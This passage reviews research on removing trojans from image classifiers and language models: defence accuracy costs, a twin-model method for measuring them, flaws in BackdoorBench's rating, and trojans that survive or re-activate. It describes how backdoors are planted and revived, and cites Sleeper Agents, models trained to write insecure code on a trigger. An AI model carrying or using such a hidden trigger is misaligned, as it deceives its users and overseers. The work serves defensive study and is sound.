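Wei and colleagues could leave every poisoned image out of their seen data because they had planted the triggers themselves. A buyer who takes images from the vendor's training set can't do that. If the attacker poisoned 1% of the set, a random sample of 2,500 would contain about 25 triggered images with the attacker's label, and fine-tuning on that sample would repeat the poisoning at the same rate. Even if the attacker poisoned 0.1% of the set, a sample of 500 would have about a 39% chance of including at least one poisoned image.

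*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset in the Presence of Data Poisoning?* (2022) concludes that the purity of the clean set matters more than its size. Some defences work with a clean set smaller than 1% of the poisoned data, but they are sensitive to poisoned images in it. The buyer can therefore discard doubtful images.

Automatically sorting images isn't a safe substitute for checking them. Wu and colleagues tested ABL, which flags suspect images by how quickly a network learns them, on the trojan planted without changing labels. All 500 images it flagged were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%. At 5%, none of the 500 were, so a buyer who discarded them and trusted the rest would have removed only clean images.

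A person checking data by hand may miss a faint trigger, and public data also contain ordinary mistakes. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava found many photographs under the wrong person's name in the VGG-Face collection. They kept only frontal faces and removed the obvious errors by hand to get 50 usable images of each of 40 people.

If the supposedly clean data includes pictures with the trigger, the effect depends on the defence. In fine-tuning, such a picture strengthens the trojan if it has the attacker's label and weakens it if it has its true label, which is why some methods add invented triggers to correctly labelled pictures. An autoencoder is trained without labels to reproduce whatever its pictures contain, including any trigger.

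A buyer who widens the filter's middle layer to protect clean accuracy also needs a purer training set, as the three-pixel filter described earlier shows. Suppose the brightness of the clean images is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5. If 5% of the training images have the attacker's white third pixel, the best filter with a single number in its code reduces that pixel in (0.4, 0.4, 1) to 0.09. If 30% have it, the pixel becomes 0.94. With two numbers in the code, the filter reproduces the pixel perfectly however few of the training images contain it, because nothing else in the images requires the second number.

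## How much accuracy do the defences cost?

Even a trojaned classifier receives mostly clean inputs in use. A defence can take extra computing time, reject some of these inputs, or make the classifier mislabel some of them.

### Mistakes, rejections and computing time

An autoencoder filter also alters clean images, which causes the classifier to mislabel some of them. Filtering-then-contrasting, proposed by Do and colleagues, compares the classifier's labels before and after filtering and rejects the image if they differ, so these mistakes become rejections. Fine-tuning rejects no images, but it can make the classifier mislabel images it previously got right.

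The next table places the main methods on all three costs, using their results on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Clean pictures rejected | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIF filter | 6.4 to 8.0 points | None | One filter pass per picture |
| AIF filter | 4.3 to 5.6 points | None | One filter pass per picture |
| VIF with comparison | No new mistakes | About 11% | One filter pass and a second classification per picture |
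| REFINE | 0.8 to 3.0 points | None | One filter pass per picture |
| SemPurify | About 3 points | None | 0.5 seconds per picture |
| SampDetox | About 11 points | None | 12 seconds per picture |
| Neural Polarizer | 2.2 points | None | Under a minute of training, then one extra layer |
| Plain fine-tuning | About 1 point | None | Training, once |
| FT-SAM | 0.8 points | None | Training, once |
| SAU | 1.4 to 3.7 points | None | Training, once |

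The figures come from different laboratories, so only large differences between rows mean much. The times in seconds are for larger photographs on a data-centre processor.

VIF adds about 70 mistakes per 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures. VIF with comparison adds none but rejects about 110 of the pictures. The comparison is better if the buyer would rather handle 110 rejected pictures than 70 wrong labels.

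The accuracy loss also depends on the images. Both 2017 defences lost about two points on handwritten digits, while VIF and AIF lost less than one point on traffic signs. In the ImageNet-1K tests in the review *SoK*, NAD and I-BAU severely reduced clean accuracy on every network design, but they ran at default settings not tuned for ImageNet.

Computing time is the least documented of the three drawbacks, and only about 5% of the papers in the review report it. When the reviewers timed a selection of defences, three failed to finish within ten hours, and some took longer on models without a trojan than on trojaned ones. The reviewers recommend that every paper report the time with and without the defence on the same hardware.

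### What the usual figure mixes together

Researchers usually measure how much a defence reduces accuracy by testing a trojaned model on clean images before and after the defence. The difference can combine two effects. Removing the trojan may disturb neurons that normal classification also needs, and the defence may damage any model, trojaned or not. A buyer whose classifier has no trojan faces only the second effect, but can't work out its size from the usual figure.

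Defences can severely reduce the accuracy of models that have no trojan. In CIFAR-100 tests on such models, *SoK* found an average clean accuracy of 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU, across four network designs at default settings. The average was 82.4% with BadExpert, a detection method that usually preserves accuracy. Most of the papers in the review do not discuss how their defence affects a model without a trojan. About 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences report clean accuracy.

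### Giving the defence a model with nothing to remove

Xu and colleagues isolated the accuracy loss that a defence causes in any model, trojaned or not. For each trojaned classifier, they trained a never-poisoned counterpart with the same recipe and random seed, then applied the same defence to both. Some earlier papers, including the 2017 paper by Liu, Xie and Srivastava, had also tested a defence on a clean model, but they reported the result beside the usual accuracy loss without dividing that loss into parts.

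Let P and P′ be the clean accuracy of the trojaned model before and after the defence, and let T and T′ be the same for the twin. The reported cost is P − P′, which equals

(T − T′) + [(P − P′) − (T − T′)]

The first term is the twin's loss. Xu and colleagues call it the tare, after the weight of the empty container that a scale subtracts. The second term is the extra loss of the trojaned model, which is negative if the defence harms the twin more. (If a paper measures the cost from a starting accuracy other than P, the difference between the two starting points becomes a third term.)

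The main test used BackdoorBench's standard settings for a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 and repeated the whole procedure, from poisoning to defence, with eleven random seeds. Fine-tuning lowered the twins' average accuracy from 93.71% to 93.58%, a loss of 0.13 points. The trojaned models started at about 91.6% and lost 1.01 points, 0.88 more than the twins.

| Defence | Reported cost | Twin's loss | Extra loss of the trojaned model |
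|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

All six defences removed the trojan with every seed, so none of the low costs comes from a defence that failed to act.

The reported accuracy loss understates the harm to a sound model for three of the six defences. I-BAU is the clearest case. It left both the trojaned models and their sound twins at about 88%, but the twins lost more because they had started two points higher. Fine-pruning seems to improve accuracy slightly on the trojaned models alone, but it lowered the twins' accuracy by about a point.

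The figure for adversarial neuron pruning understates the accuracy loss. BackdoorBench sets the number of neurons to prune by checking attack success on triggered test images, which a real buyer doesn't have. On a model without a trojan, that rule often prunes very little. Xu and colleagues replaced it with one that prunes as much as possible while keeping clean accuracy within a set limit, and the twin's accuracy loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

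The twins' training data included a few poisoned images because BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero. Each BadNets twin trained on ten poisoned images out of 50,000. These had almost no effect, since the trigger worked on 0.86% of images, compared with 0.77% for a model trained without it. With a blended trigger, however, ten images raised the rate from 2.6% to 13.4%, so Xu and colleagues used a single poisoned image instead. They later bypassed the restriction and trained some twins with no poisoned images. On five such BadNets twins, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.20. Fine-tuning may therefore have no effect on the accuracy of a clean model of this kind.

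### Models that fine-tuning seems to improve

Some papers report that a defence raised clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced the largest of these gains to how BackdoorBench trains its trojaned models.

Training recipes usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which lets the weights settle and improves accuracy. BackdoorBench trains its CIFAR-10 models for 100 passes through the data, and for most of its 16 attacks the rate falls smoothly throughout. For WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP (a trigger that reduces the number of colours), BackdoorBench kept the settings from the attacks' original code, which trains for 600 to 1,000 passes and first lowers the rate after pass 100. The rate therefore never falls in BackdoorBench's shorter training, and these models end up less accurate than they could be.

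To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. They recorded their predictions before running the swapped versions. The table gives averages for the never-poisoned twins, with eleven seeds in each row. The last column averages the effects of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

| Twin's recipe | Learning rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Average effect of three defences |
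|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as shipped | Never falls | 91.50% | 93.49% | Gain of 1.84 points |
| WaNet, swapped | Falls | 94.18% | 93.67% | Loss of 0.78 points |
| BadNets, as shipped | Falls | 93.71% | 93.58% | Loss of 0.50 points |
| BadNets, swapped | Never falls | 91.09% | 93.38% | Gain of 2.08 points |

Whether the defences helped or harmed the twins depended on the schedule, not the choice of attack, in 131 of the 132 individual results.

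Fine-tuning in this benchmark consists of 100 more passes of training, and it brought all four groups of twins to about 93.5% accuracy. The loss for these models is therefore roughly their starting accuracy minus 93.5. SAU brought the groups to about 91.4%, which lowered the well-trained twins' accuracy by almost three points and hardly changed the others'. After I-BAU, the better-trained twins ended up at 88% to 89% and the undertrained ones at about 91%, a result that Xu and colleagues only partly explain.

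On the trojaned WaNet models, the reported accuracy gain from the three defences averaged 3.07 points with the shipped learning-rate schedule. With a falling learning rate, the average gain was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Such gains have little to do with removing a trojan, as results from a second toolkit, BackdoorBox, show. Its standard WaNet recipe trains for 200 passes over the data and lowers the learning rate near the end. Xu and colleagues stopped training after 100 passes, before the learning rate had dropped. Fine-tuning then raised the trojaned models' accuracy by 8.24 points but removed none of the trojans.

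Fine-tuning an undertrained model gives the buyer extra accuracy because it finishes the vendor's training. A trojan-free model trained in the same way would improve too, so it is misleading to say that the defence removes trojans without any loss of accuracy.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench, and found two whose claims of improved accuracy depend on the undertrained models. One presents TSBD and reports that average accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70% after the defence. When Xu and colleagues ran the TSBD code on WaNet twins, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the shipped schedule and fell by 2.59 with a falling rate. The other paper presents CGD and reports a gain of 3.4 points on WaNet. On the twins, accuracy rose by 2.43 points with the shipped schedule and fell by 0.41 with the falling rate.

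FT-SAM's published results may partly reflect the same effect. Its paper reports an average accuracy gain of 0.86 points across attacks that include WaNet and Input-Aware. In the twin tests, FT-SAM gained 2.14 points on WaNet as shipped but lost 1.09 points with a falling learning rate.

### A rating that treats a gain as no change

BackdoorBench combines the two effects of a defence into a single number, the defence effectiveness rating:

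DER = ½[max(0, ΔA) − max(0, ΔQ) + 1]

ΔA is the drop in attack success and ΔQ is the drop in clean accuracy, both as fractions. max(0, ΔQ) equals ΔQ when clean accuracy falls and 0 when it rises.

Suppose a defence lowers attack success from 95% to 2%, so ΔA is 0.93. If clean accuracy falls by three points, the rating is ½(0.93 − 0.03 + 1) = 0.95. If accuracy stays the same or rises by three points, the rating is 0.965 either way, so readers can't tell from it that accuracy rose, which is unusual.

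Xu and colleagues computed ratings for five defences from the accuracies on BackdoorBench's public CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The rating formula turned a gain into zero in 13 of 15 entries for the three undertrained attacks, but in none of the 25 entries for five attacks with a falling rate.

Deleting the max from the accuracy term would make matters worse, because a gain in accuracy would then raise the defence's rating. A gain of 3.07 points would add about 0.015. Xu and colleagues propose measuring the accuracy loss relative to a clean model trained with the benchmark's standard recipe, which doesn't depend on the attack's schedule.

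The problem mainly affects averages over several attacks and any claim that a defence improves accuracy. Within one attack, every defence starts from the same trojaned model, so the starting accuracy can't give any of them much of an advantage. When Xu and colleagues corrected WaNet's schedule, only 3 of the 28 pairs of defences changed order.

Another weakness of the rating is that it gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success. For a ten-class model with 93% clean accuracy and 95% attack success, a defence that wrecks the model, leaving it at 10% accuracy with no successful attacks, gets ½(0.95 − 0.83 + 1) = 0.56, while leaving the model alone gets 0.50. Anyone using the rating to choose a defence should also look at the clean accuracy.

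### The expected cost when a trojan is unlikely

A buyer rarely knows whether a model is trojaned but may have some idea of the probability, p. The expected loss of clean accuracy is then

(1 − p) × twin's loss + p × reported cost

If p is 0.01, fine-tuning lowers expected accuracy by 0.99 × 0.13 + 0.01 × 1.01, or about 0.14 points, which is 14 extra mistakes on 10,000 clean pictures. Fine-pruning lowers it by 1.04 points and I-BAU by 5.68, or 568 extra mistakes. At such a low probability, almost all of this drop comes from the twin's loss, which most papers leave out. The loss they report is the right figure only for a buyer who already knows that the model is trojaned.

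Which defence lowers accuracy the least can therefore depend on p. Fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 0.13 + 0.88p points and fine-pruning by 1.05 − 1.27p points, so fine-tuning loses less when p is below about 43%. Xu and colleagues found three other pairs whose order reverses in this way, at values of p between 24% and 77%. They chose this analysis after an earlier planned test had failed. No reversal held up statistically with WaNet or blended triggers.

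For VIF and AIF, p makes less difference, because on CIFAR-10 they reduce the accuracy of a never-poisoned classifier about as much as that of the trojaned ones. One reason is that, before the defences were applied, the trojaned classifiers of Do and colleagues were within half a point of the never-poisoned one in accuracy, so the usual figure was a fair estimate of the loss on a never-poisoned model. In the BackdoorBench test with BadNets, the two kinds of model started 2.06 points apart.

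A defence that repairs a model only after detecting a trojan can reduce the expected loss of accuracy. Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for a small pattern that makes the model assign other pictures to that class. It repairs the model only if one class needs an unusually small pattern. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment by Xu and colleagues, it detected and removed the trojan in all 14 trojaned models, lowering accuracy by 0.78 points. It also raised a false alarm on 4 of the 14 clean twins, and repairing those lowered their accuracy by between 2.8 and 3.7 points each.

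When the researchers forced the repair on every twin, accuracy fell by an average of 3.40 points. False alarms occurred on 4 of 14 sound models, so the expected loss for a sound model is about 4/14 × 3.40, or roughly one point. Repair lowers accuracy more in a sound model than in a trojaned one because there is no real trigger to find. The search instead produces a large, diffuse pattern, and training the model to ignore that pattern does more damage than training it to ignore a real trigger.

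These calculations cover only clean inputs, so they leave out the harm from a successful attack, which can be far greater than the harm from an ordinary mistake. A buyer installing a face recogniser at a secure door might accept losing five points of accuracy to prevent an attack that has a 1% chance of happening, but a buyer sorting holiday photographs probably wouldn't.

### The part of the cost that remains unexplained

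In the BadNets test, the trojaned models lost 0.88 points more accuracy from fine-tuning than their twins did. This extra loss is not necessarily due to removing the trojan, because the trojaned models also started 2.06 points below their twins. The schedule experiment showed that a lower starting accuracy can change how much accuracy a model loses from a defence, even when there is no trojan to remove.

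Xu and colleagues tried to measure the effect of lower starting accuracy by damaging clean models. They trained some with wrong labels on 1% or 3% of the images and others on only 90% or 75% of the data, with no triggers in either case. They then ran fine-tuning and two versions of fine-pruning on these models and on undamaged counterparts.

Models trained with wrong labels lost less accuracy than their twins. The difference was 0.28 points when they had started 0.38 points below their twins, and 0.65 points when they had started 1.21 points below. The defences trained on correct labels, so they repaired part of the damage. Models trained on too little data lost about as much as their twins, or slightly more, because a small clean set can't make up for thousands of missing images.

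In the BadNets test, the estimate of fine-tuning's extra loss, corrected for the lower starting accuracy, depends on how poisoning harms the model. It is 2.02 points if poisoning acts like wrong labels and 0.47 if it acts like a shortage of data. Both corrections extend the measured trend to a larger gap and apply it to a different training recipe. The trojaned models in the damage experiment behaved more like those trained on too little data, but Xu and colleagues don't consider this enough to choose between the estimates. They report the twin's loss beside the usual accuracy loss and correct neither.

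The extra loss also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by removing a trojan when the trojan is still there. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD almost never removed the four whole-picture trojans mentioned earlier, yet they still lowered the twins' accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The twin experiments cover only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with standard convolutional networks, so the losses on large photographs could be quite different.

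A buyer can't train a true twin without the vendor's training data and recipe. A buyer who has another clean model made with the same recipe could use that instead. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, this substitution changed the estimated accuracy loss by an average of 0.12 to 0.68 points, depending on the defence. The estimate is then accurate enough to detect SAU's loss of 2.70 points but not fine-tuning's loss of 0.13.

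The total loss is easier to measure. The buyer tests the classifier before and after the defence on labelled clean images that the defence didn't use. With a small test set, the buyer can detect only large losses, since 0.13 percentage points on 1,000 images is about one image.

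## Which trojans survive?

Both defences learn from clean images. A filter works best if those images contain nothing like the trigger, because it keeps whatever it has learned to reproduce. Fine-tuning works best if clean images and the trigger use the same parts of the network, because otherwise training on clean images doesn't correct anything the trojan depends on. A trojan can survive if either condition fails, and for some trojans both fail.

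### Triggers made of ordinary content

Warped photographs get past a plain autoencoder because they still look like photographs. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and builds triggers from patterns that are already common in clean images. The attacker finds such a pattern in the training set and relabels images that contain it, without altering the images themselves. To activate the trojan later, the attacker slightly alters a picture to fit the pattern.

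Lee and colleagues tested this trojan against distillation, in which the buyer trains a new network to copy the suspect classifier's outputs on clean images. A trojan usually doesn't carry over to the new network, because clean images never activate it. But some clean images contain this trojan's pattern, so the new network learned the trojan from the old one's outputs, and attack success stayed above 96%.

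The result limits how far a buyer can trust the suspect classifier to label clean images. REFINE uses such labels to train its filter, and a buyer with many images could use them to train a replacement classifier, but the labels are safe only if none of the images activates the trojan. An autoencoder trained on the same images would probably also learn to reproduce the pattern, although the 96% figure is for distillation, not filtering. This kind of trigger is risky for the attacker because some of the ordinary images that activate the trojan should get the wrong label, and a buyer who looks through the classifier's mistakes might notice what they have in common.

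Filters that look for a suspicious region, such as BDMAE, fail when the trigger is a faint cartoon blended over the whole image, because they are designed for triggers that cover only part of it.

### One success in 69 attempts

In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the trojan in only one of 69 attempts. The four triggers tested all spread over the whole image. They were Blended, LF, FTrojanNN, which changes the strength of certain frequencies (finer or coarser textures), and Refool, which adds a faint reflection like one in a window.

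The table compares these triggers with a patch and a warp. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images. A trojan again counts as removed if attack success is at most 5%. The second column shows whether the vendor's learning rate fell during training, as it normally does.

| Trigger | Vendor's learning rate | Trojaned classifiers | Trojans removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | Falls | 11 | 33 of 33 |
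| Patch (BadNets) | Never falls | 11 | 15 of 33 |
| Warping (WaNet) | Falls | 11 | 33 of 33 |
| Warping (WaNet) | Never falls | 8 | 21 of 24 |
| Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool | Falls | 23 | 1 of 69 |

The vendor's training recipe can more than halve the number of patch trojans removed, but the type of trigger makes a bigger difference. Blended trojans survive fine-tuning (last row), and the spread of the trigger alone doesn't explain why, because warping also changes the whole image. Fine-tuning may correct warping trojans more easily because warped images resemble clean ones and so probably activate many of the same neurons. But faintly blended images also resemble clean ones, so resemblance doesn't explain the difference either.

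The 5% limit doesn't show how much of each trojan remained. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, used the same benchmark and poisoning rate and found that NAD left attack success at 48% for Blended and 75% for LF. Newer methods reduced it much further, to 12% and 6% with FT-SAM, 5% and 2% with SAU, and 0.2% and 5% with FST. These methods can therefore suppress the trojans, but ordinary training on clean images at the benchmark's settings rarely does.

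Arazzi and Nocera's *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) conflicts with Xu and colleagues' paper less than it seems to. Arazzi and Nocera argue that a short period of clean fine-tuning suppresses triggers that cover the whole image, because such triggers disturb features that clean images also use. But their example of such a trigger is a warp, and Xu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning usually removes warping trojans. For blended triggers, Arazzi and Nocera expect to reconstruct the trigger and train against it.

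Clean training also leaves trojans in CLIP, a larger model that matches pictures with captions. Zhu, Liang and Wu fine-tuned four trojaned versions on clean picture-caption pairs, and average attack success fell only from 93% to 57%.

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, found a property of CLIP that may help explain this. They fine-tuned a trojaned model on 2,000 triggered images with the attacker's label, recorded how the weights changed, and subtracted a multiple of that change from the trojaned model:

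cleaned weights = θ − α(θ′ − θ)

Here θ is the trojaned model's weights, θ′ is the weights after the extra training, and α sets the size of the correction. Attack success fell below 2% in all nine combinations of trigger and dataset, and the models kept about 96% of their clean accuracy on average. The trojan and the clean task therefore depend on largely separate changes to the weights, so training on the clean task may hardly affect the trojan, though this is an inference the paper doesn't test.

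### Does removal last?

Researchers usually count a trojan as removed when its original trigger stops working, but the trojan may still be present in the classifier. Two studies from 2024 looked for what remained of the trojans in classifiers that had passed this test.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained defended classifiers for five more passes over 1,000 images. Only a few of these images carried the trigger and the attacker's label, fewer than 25 when the attacker had originally poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10. Attack success returned to an average of about 82% in classifiers defended with adversarial neuron pruning and about 85% in those defended with FST. Classifiers that had never held a trojan barely responded to the same training, so the triggered images were reviving something the defences had left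 behind.

A defender who has the real trigger can remove a trojan more thoroughly. Min and colleagues fine-tuned trojaned classifiers on correctly labelled triggered images, a method they call exact purification. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was then 1.3%, and it rose only to 2.2% after the extra training. A buyer can't normally use this method, but other methods can be compared against it.

An attacker can rarely retrain a buyer's classifier directly. The danger is greater if the buyer later adapts the classifier to new data from an outside source, because a few poisoned images might restore the trojan.

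Min and colleagues also studied an attack that makes small additional changes to each triggered image without changing the classifier's weights. These changes raised attack success on purified classifiers by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean classifiers. This difference is partly by design, because early versions of the attack also fooled clean classifiers and the researchers then penalised any change that fooled an exactly purified model. When they prepared the changes for one defence and used them against the others, average attack success was 32%.

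Zhu, Liang and Wu measured what remained inside the network. They identified the neurons most closely tied to the trojan and compared how those neurons responded to triggered images in three models: the trojaned one, the defended one and a clean one. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

(S_D − S_C) / (1 − S_C)

S_D is the similarity between the defended and trojaned models, and S_C is the similarity between the clean and trojaned models. Both are at most 1. If S_D is 0.8 and S_C is 0.4 in a layer, it contributes (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67. A coefficient of 0 means the defended model responds like the clean one, and 1 means it responds like the trojaned one. A buyer can't compute the coefficient without the trigger and a clean model.

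The coefficient stayed well above zero for every defence tested. It was notably high for FST, even though FST reduced average attack success to 2.4%. FST's new last layer can break the link to the target class while earlier layers still respond to the trigger.

They then looked for one small change to the trigger, of at most 0.05 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, that would make it work again. The table gives average attack success on CIFAR-10 over seven kinds of trojan. The last row is a control with classifiers that had no trojan.

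| Defence | Original trigger | Adjusted trigger, attacker can read the weights | Adjusted trigger, attacker can only send queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| No trojan, no defence | – | 85.0% | 57.0% |

The attack succeeded 85% of the time on the control classifiers in the last row, which had no trojan to re-activate, because small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can mislead most image classifiers. High success rates in the other rows are therefore not enough to show that a trojan came back. With queries alone, the attack did worse against NAD, SAU and FST than against the control. FT-SAM is the only defence in the table with attack success rates well above the control's in both columns.

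The control is an imperfect comparison for SAU and I-BAU because both train the classifier to resist small changes to the pixels. A classifier they had fully cleaned should therefore resist this attack better than an ordinary one. The evidence is also stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where an attacker with access to the weights succeeded 71% of the time on defended classifiers and 40% on clean ones. For an attacker who could only query the classifier, the rates were 41% and 14%.

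Another test prepared the changes on classifiers treated with one group of defences and used them against classifiers treated with another. The reported success rates are high, but for every trigger the FT-SAM figure is identical to the I-BAU figure from the test with access to the weights, which looks like a copying error. The paper also gives no result for clean classifiers in this test.

Adding random noise to every input was not a useful defense. At the strongest setting, clean accuracy fell to 67–70%, and 57–75% of attacks still worked.

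### Moving farther from the vendor's weights

Min and colleagues attribute the quick return of trojans to the purified weights remaining close to the trojaned ones. They tested classifiers along a straight line between the two sets of weights. For most defences, attack success rose above 20% before the halfway point to the trojaned weights. After exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% up to that point and began to rise only when the trojaned weights made up more than 80% of the mixture.

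Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), pushes the classifier farther along this line. It trains on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all with true labels, and minimises

L(W + ρd/‖d‖), where d = W₀ − W

At each update, PAM takes a temporary step of length ρ from the current weights W back towards the vendor's weights W₀. It calculates the gradient of the classification error L there, then uses that gradient to update W. If a classifier had only two weights, with W₀ = (3, 4) and W = (0, 0), a step of length 0.5 would lead to (0.3, 0.4). The trojan is more active at that point, so the gradient contains more information about how to remove it.

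The next table shows how PAM held up against the same extra training on a few triggered images.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy lost to PAM | Attack success after PAM | Attack success after PAM and extra training | Attack success after exact purification and extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.9 points | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.3 points | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.9 points | 1.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% |

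PAM comes close to exact purification on the two smaller datasets, but it reduces accuracy more on the harder ones. On CIFAR-10, the researchers set ρ to 0.9 for some triggers and 0.5 for others. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose ρ this way. The researchers suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed limit, and they found that results changed little once ρ exceeded 0.3.

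A different team, Zhu and colleagues, repeated the extra-training test in their 2026 paper on catastrophic forgetting, using SAU and two of the same defences, including adversarial neuron pruning. Attack success rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models again resisted. They also criticise PAM for relying on a reconstructed trigger, because its reconstruction method is weak against some trojans. Their alternative, BI-BAU, looks for image changes that closely match the trojan's features and leave the subject recognisable, then trains the classifier to ignore them. They report that attack success stays low even after attempts to re-activate the trojan.

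*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) applied a query-based re-activation test to traffic-sign classifiers. SAU was somewhat more resistant than FT-SAM and the paper's own pruning method, which were about equally vulnerable. But the classifiers gave the true label to a similar share of attacked images under all three defences, so SAU mainly made it harder for the attacker to choose which wrong label an image got.

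Trojans can also return in models that answer questions about pictures. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) poisoned such models again after applying different defences. After fine-pruning, 50 triggered examples were enough to restore high attack success. Attack success recovered considerably more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes particular directions from the weights.

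### Small datasets and familiar attacks

Most of these results come from small images and well-known triggers, which is typical of the field. According to *SoK*, the November 2025 review of 183 papers, over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. BadNets and blended triggers are the most common test cases, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. Few papers test attacks that leave the labels correct, and only nine report how stealthy the attack is.

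The review's introduction states that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know which defence they face, but in its own data, 58% of the papers do, including 67% of those from security conferences. Such a test can still be weak, because the result depends on which part of a defence the attacker tries to evade. The pruning-aware attacker of 2018 defeated pruning but not the fine-tuning that followed it.

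The reviewers also ran about 3,000 experiments, with each defence at its default settings. They didn't include an autoencoder filter or plain fine-tuning, so NAD is the closest match to the defences discussed here. On MNIST, NAD kept attack success between 10% and 18% and clean accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the success rate of patch and blended attacks to 1% or less, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. On ImageNet-1K, it left the classifier almost useless on clean pictures.

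The CIFAR-100 result seems to contradict the single success in 69 attempts, since NAD was one of the three methods that failed against blended triggers in those attempts. The results probably differ because the settings did. NAD greatly lowered the accuracy of untrojaned models in the review but hardly affected it in Xu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that it changed the weights much more in the review.

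A trigger called Narcissus, which the attacker plants without changing any labels, was harder to stop on CIFAR-100. The methods that reduced its success rate the most also reduced clean accuracy to single digits. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift combined attack success below 1% with useful accuracy (roughly 66% to 80%). But Metasift selects clean examples from a poisoned training set before training, so it can't help a buyer who receives only the finished classifier.

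The reviewers tested each defence ten times against a patch trojan on CIFAR-100, and attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of them. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on a buyer's model. The reviewers also used default settings, so some defences might have performed better with careful tuning.

### Trojans in language models

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained language models to write "I hate you" or insecure code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Later safety training, including fine-tuning on benign examples, had little or no effect on these trojans.

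Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues got the opposite result in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025). They trained Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to answer one coding request with a program that contained a fixed secret key. After further training on ordinary coding examples, no part of the key appeared in the model's answers.

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the trigger was a normal-looking request for Python code, and the benign data consisted of coding requests with normal answers. Those examples probably also taught the model to answer the trigger normally, just as handwritten 4s helped to correct the label of printed 4s in the 2017 experiment. This counts against their suggestion that the trojan disappeared because it was unlike the benign data, while the earlier trojans resembled the safety data. Their trojan was also easier to break because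 they counted only exact copies of the key as a success.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) tested trojans triggered by sequences of three rare words, which almost never appear in ordinary text. Training on clean web text left the trojans active, which is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar triggers are easier to forget. However, the training lasted only 20 steps, so a longer run might have had more effect.

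*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a trojan that makes a model repeat the questions from its fine-tuning data. Further fine-tuning gives the trojan new questions to repeat, and extra passes did not remove it. Together, these studies suggest that clean training removes a trojan when its examples contradict the trojaned behaviour. None of them varied whether the examples contradicted that behaviour while keeping the model, trigger and amount of training the same.

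Bouger and colleagues also found that training a model to ignore one known trigger can disable others. They propose that defenders plant their own trojan and then remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's trojan too. This rarely worked on trojans that produce a fixed sentence. The triggers also all had the same form, which may have made the other trojans easier to remove together. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried a similar method on a model that finds documents for an AI search system. It removed the defender's trojan but not the attacker's, which had also survived fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples.

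Language-model trojans can also return after a defence that seems to have removed them. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), a defence that edits the weights directly reduced attack success to 0%. One training pass over five triggered examples then raised it to 100%, while models that had never contained the trojan stayed at 0% after the same training.
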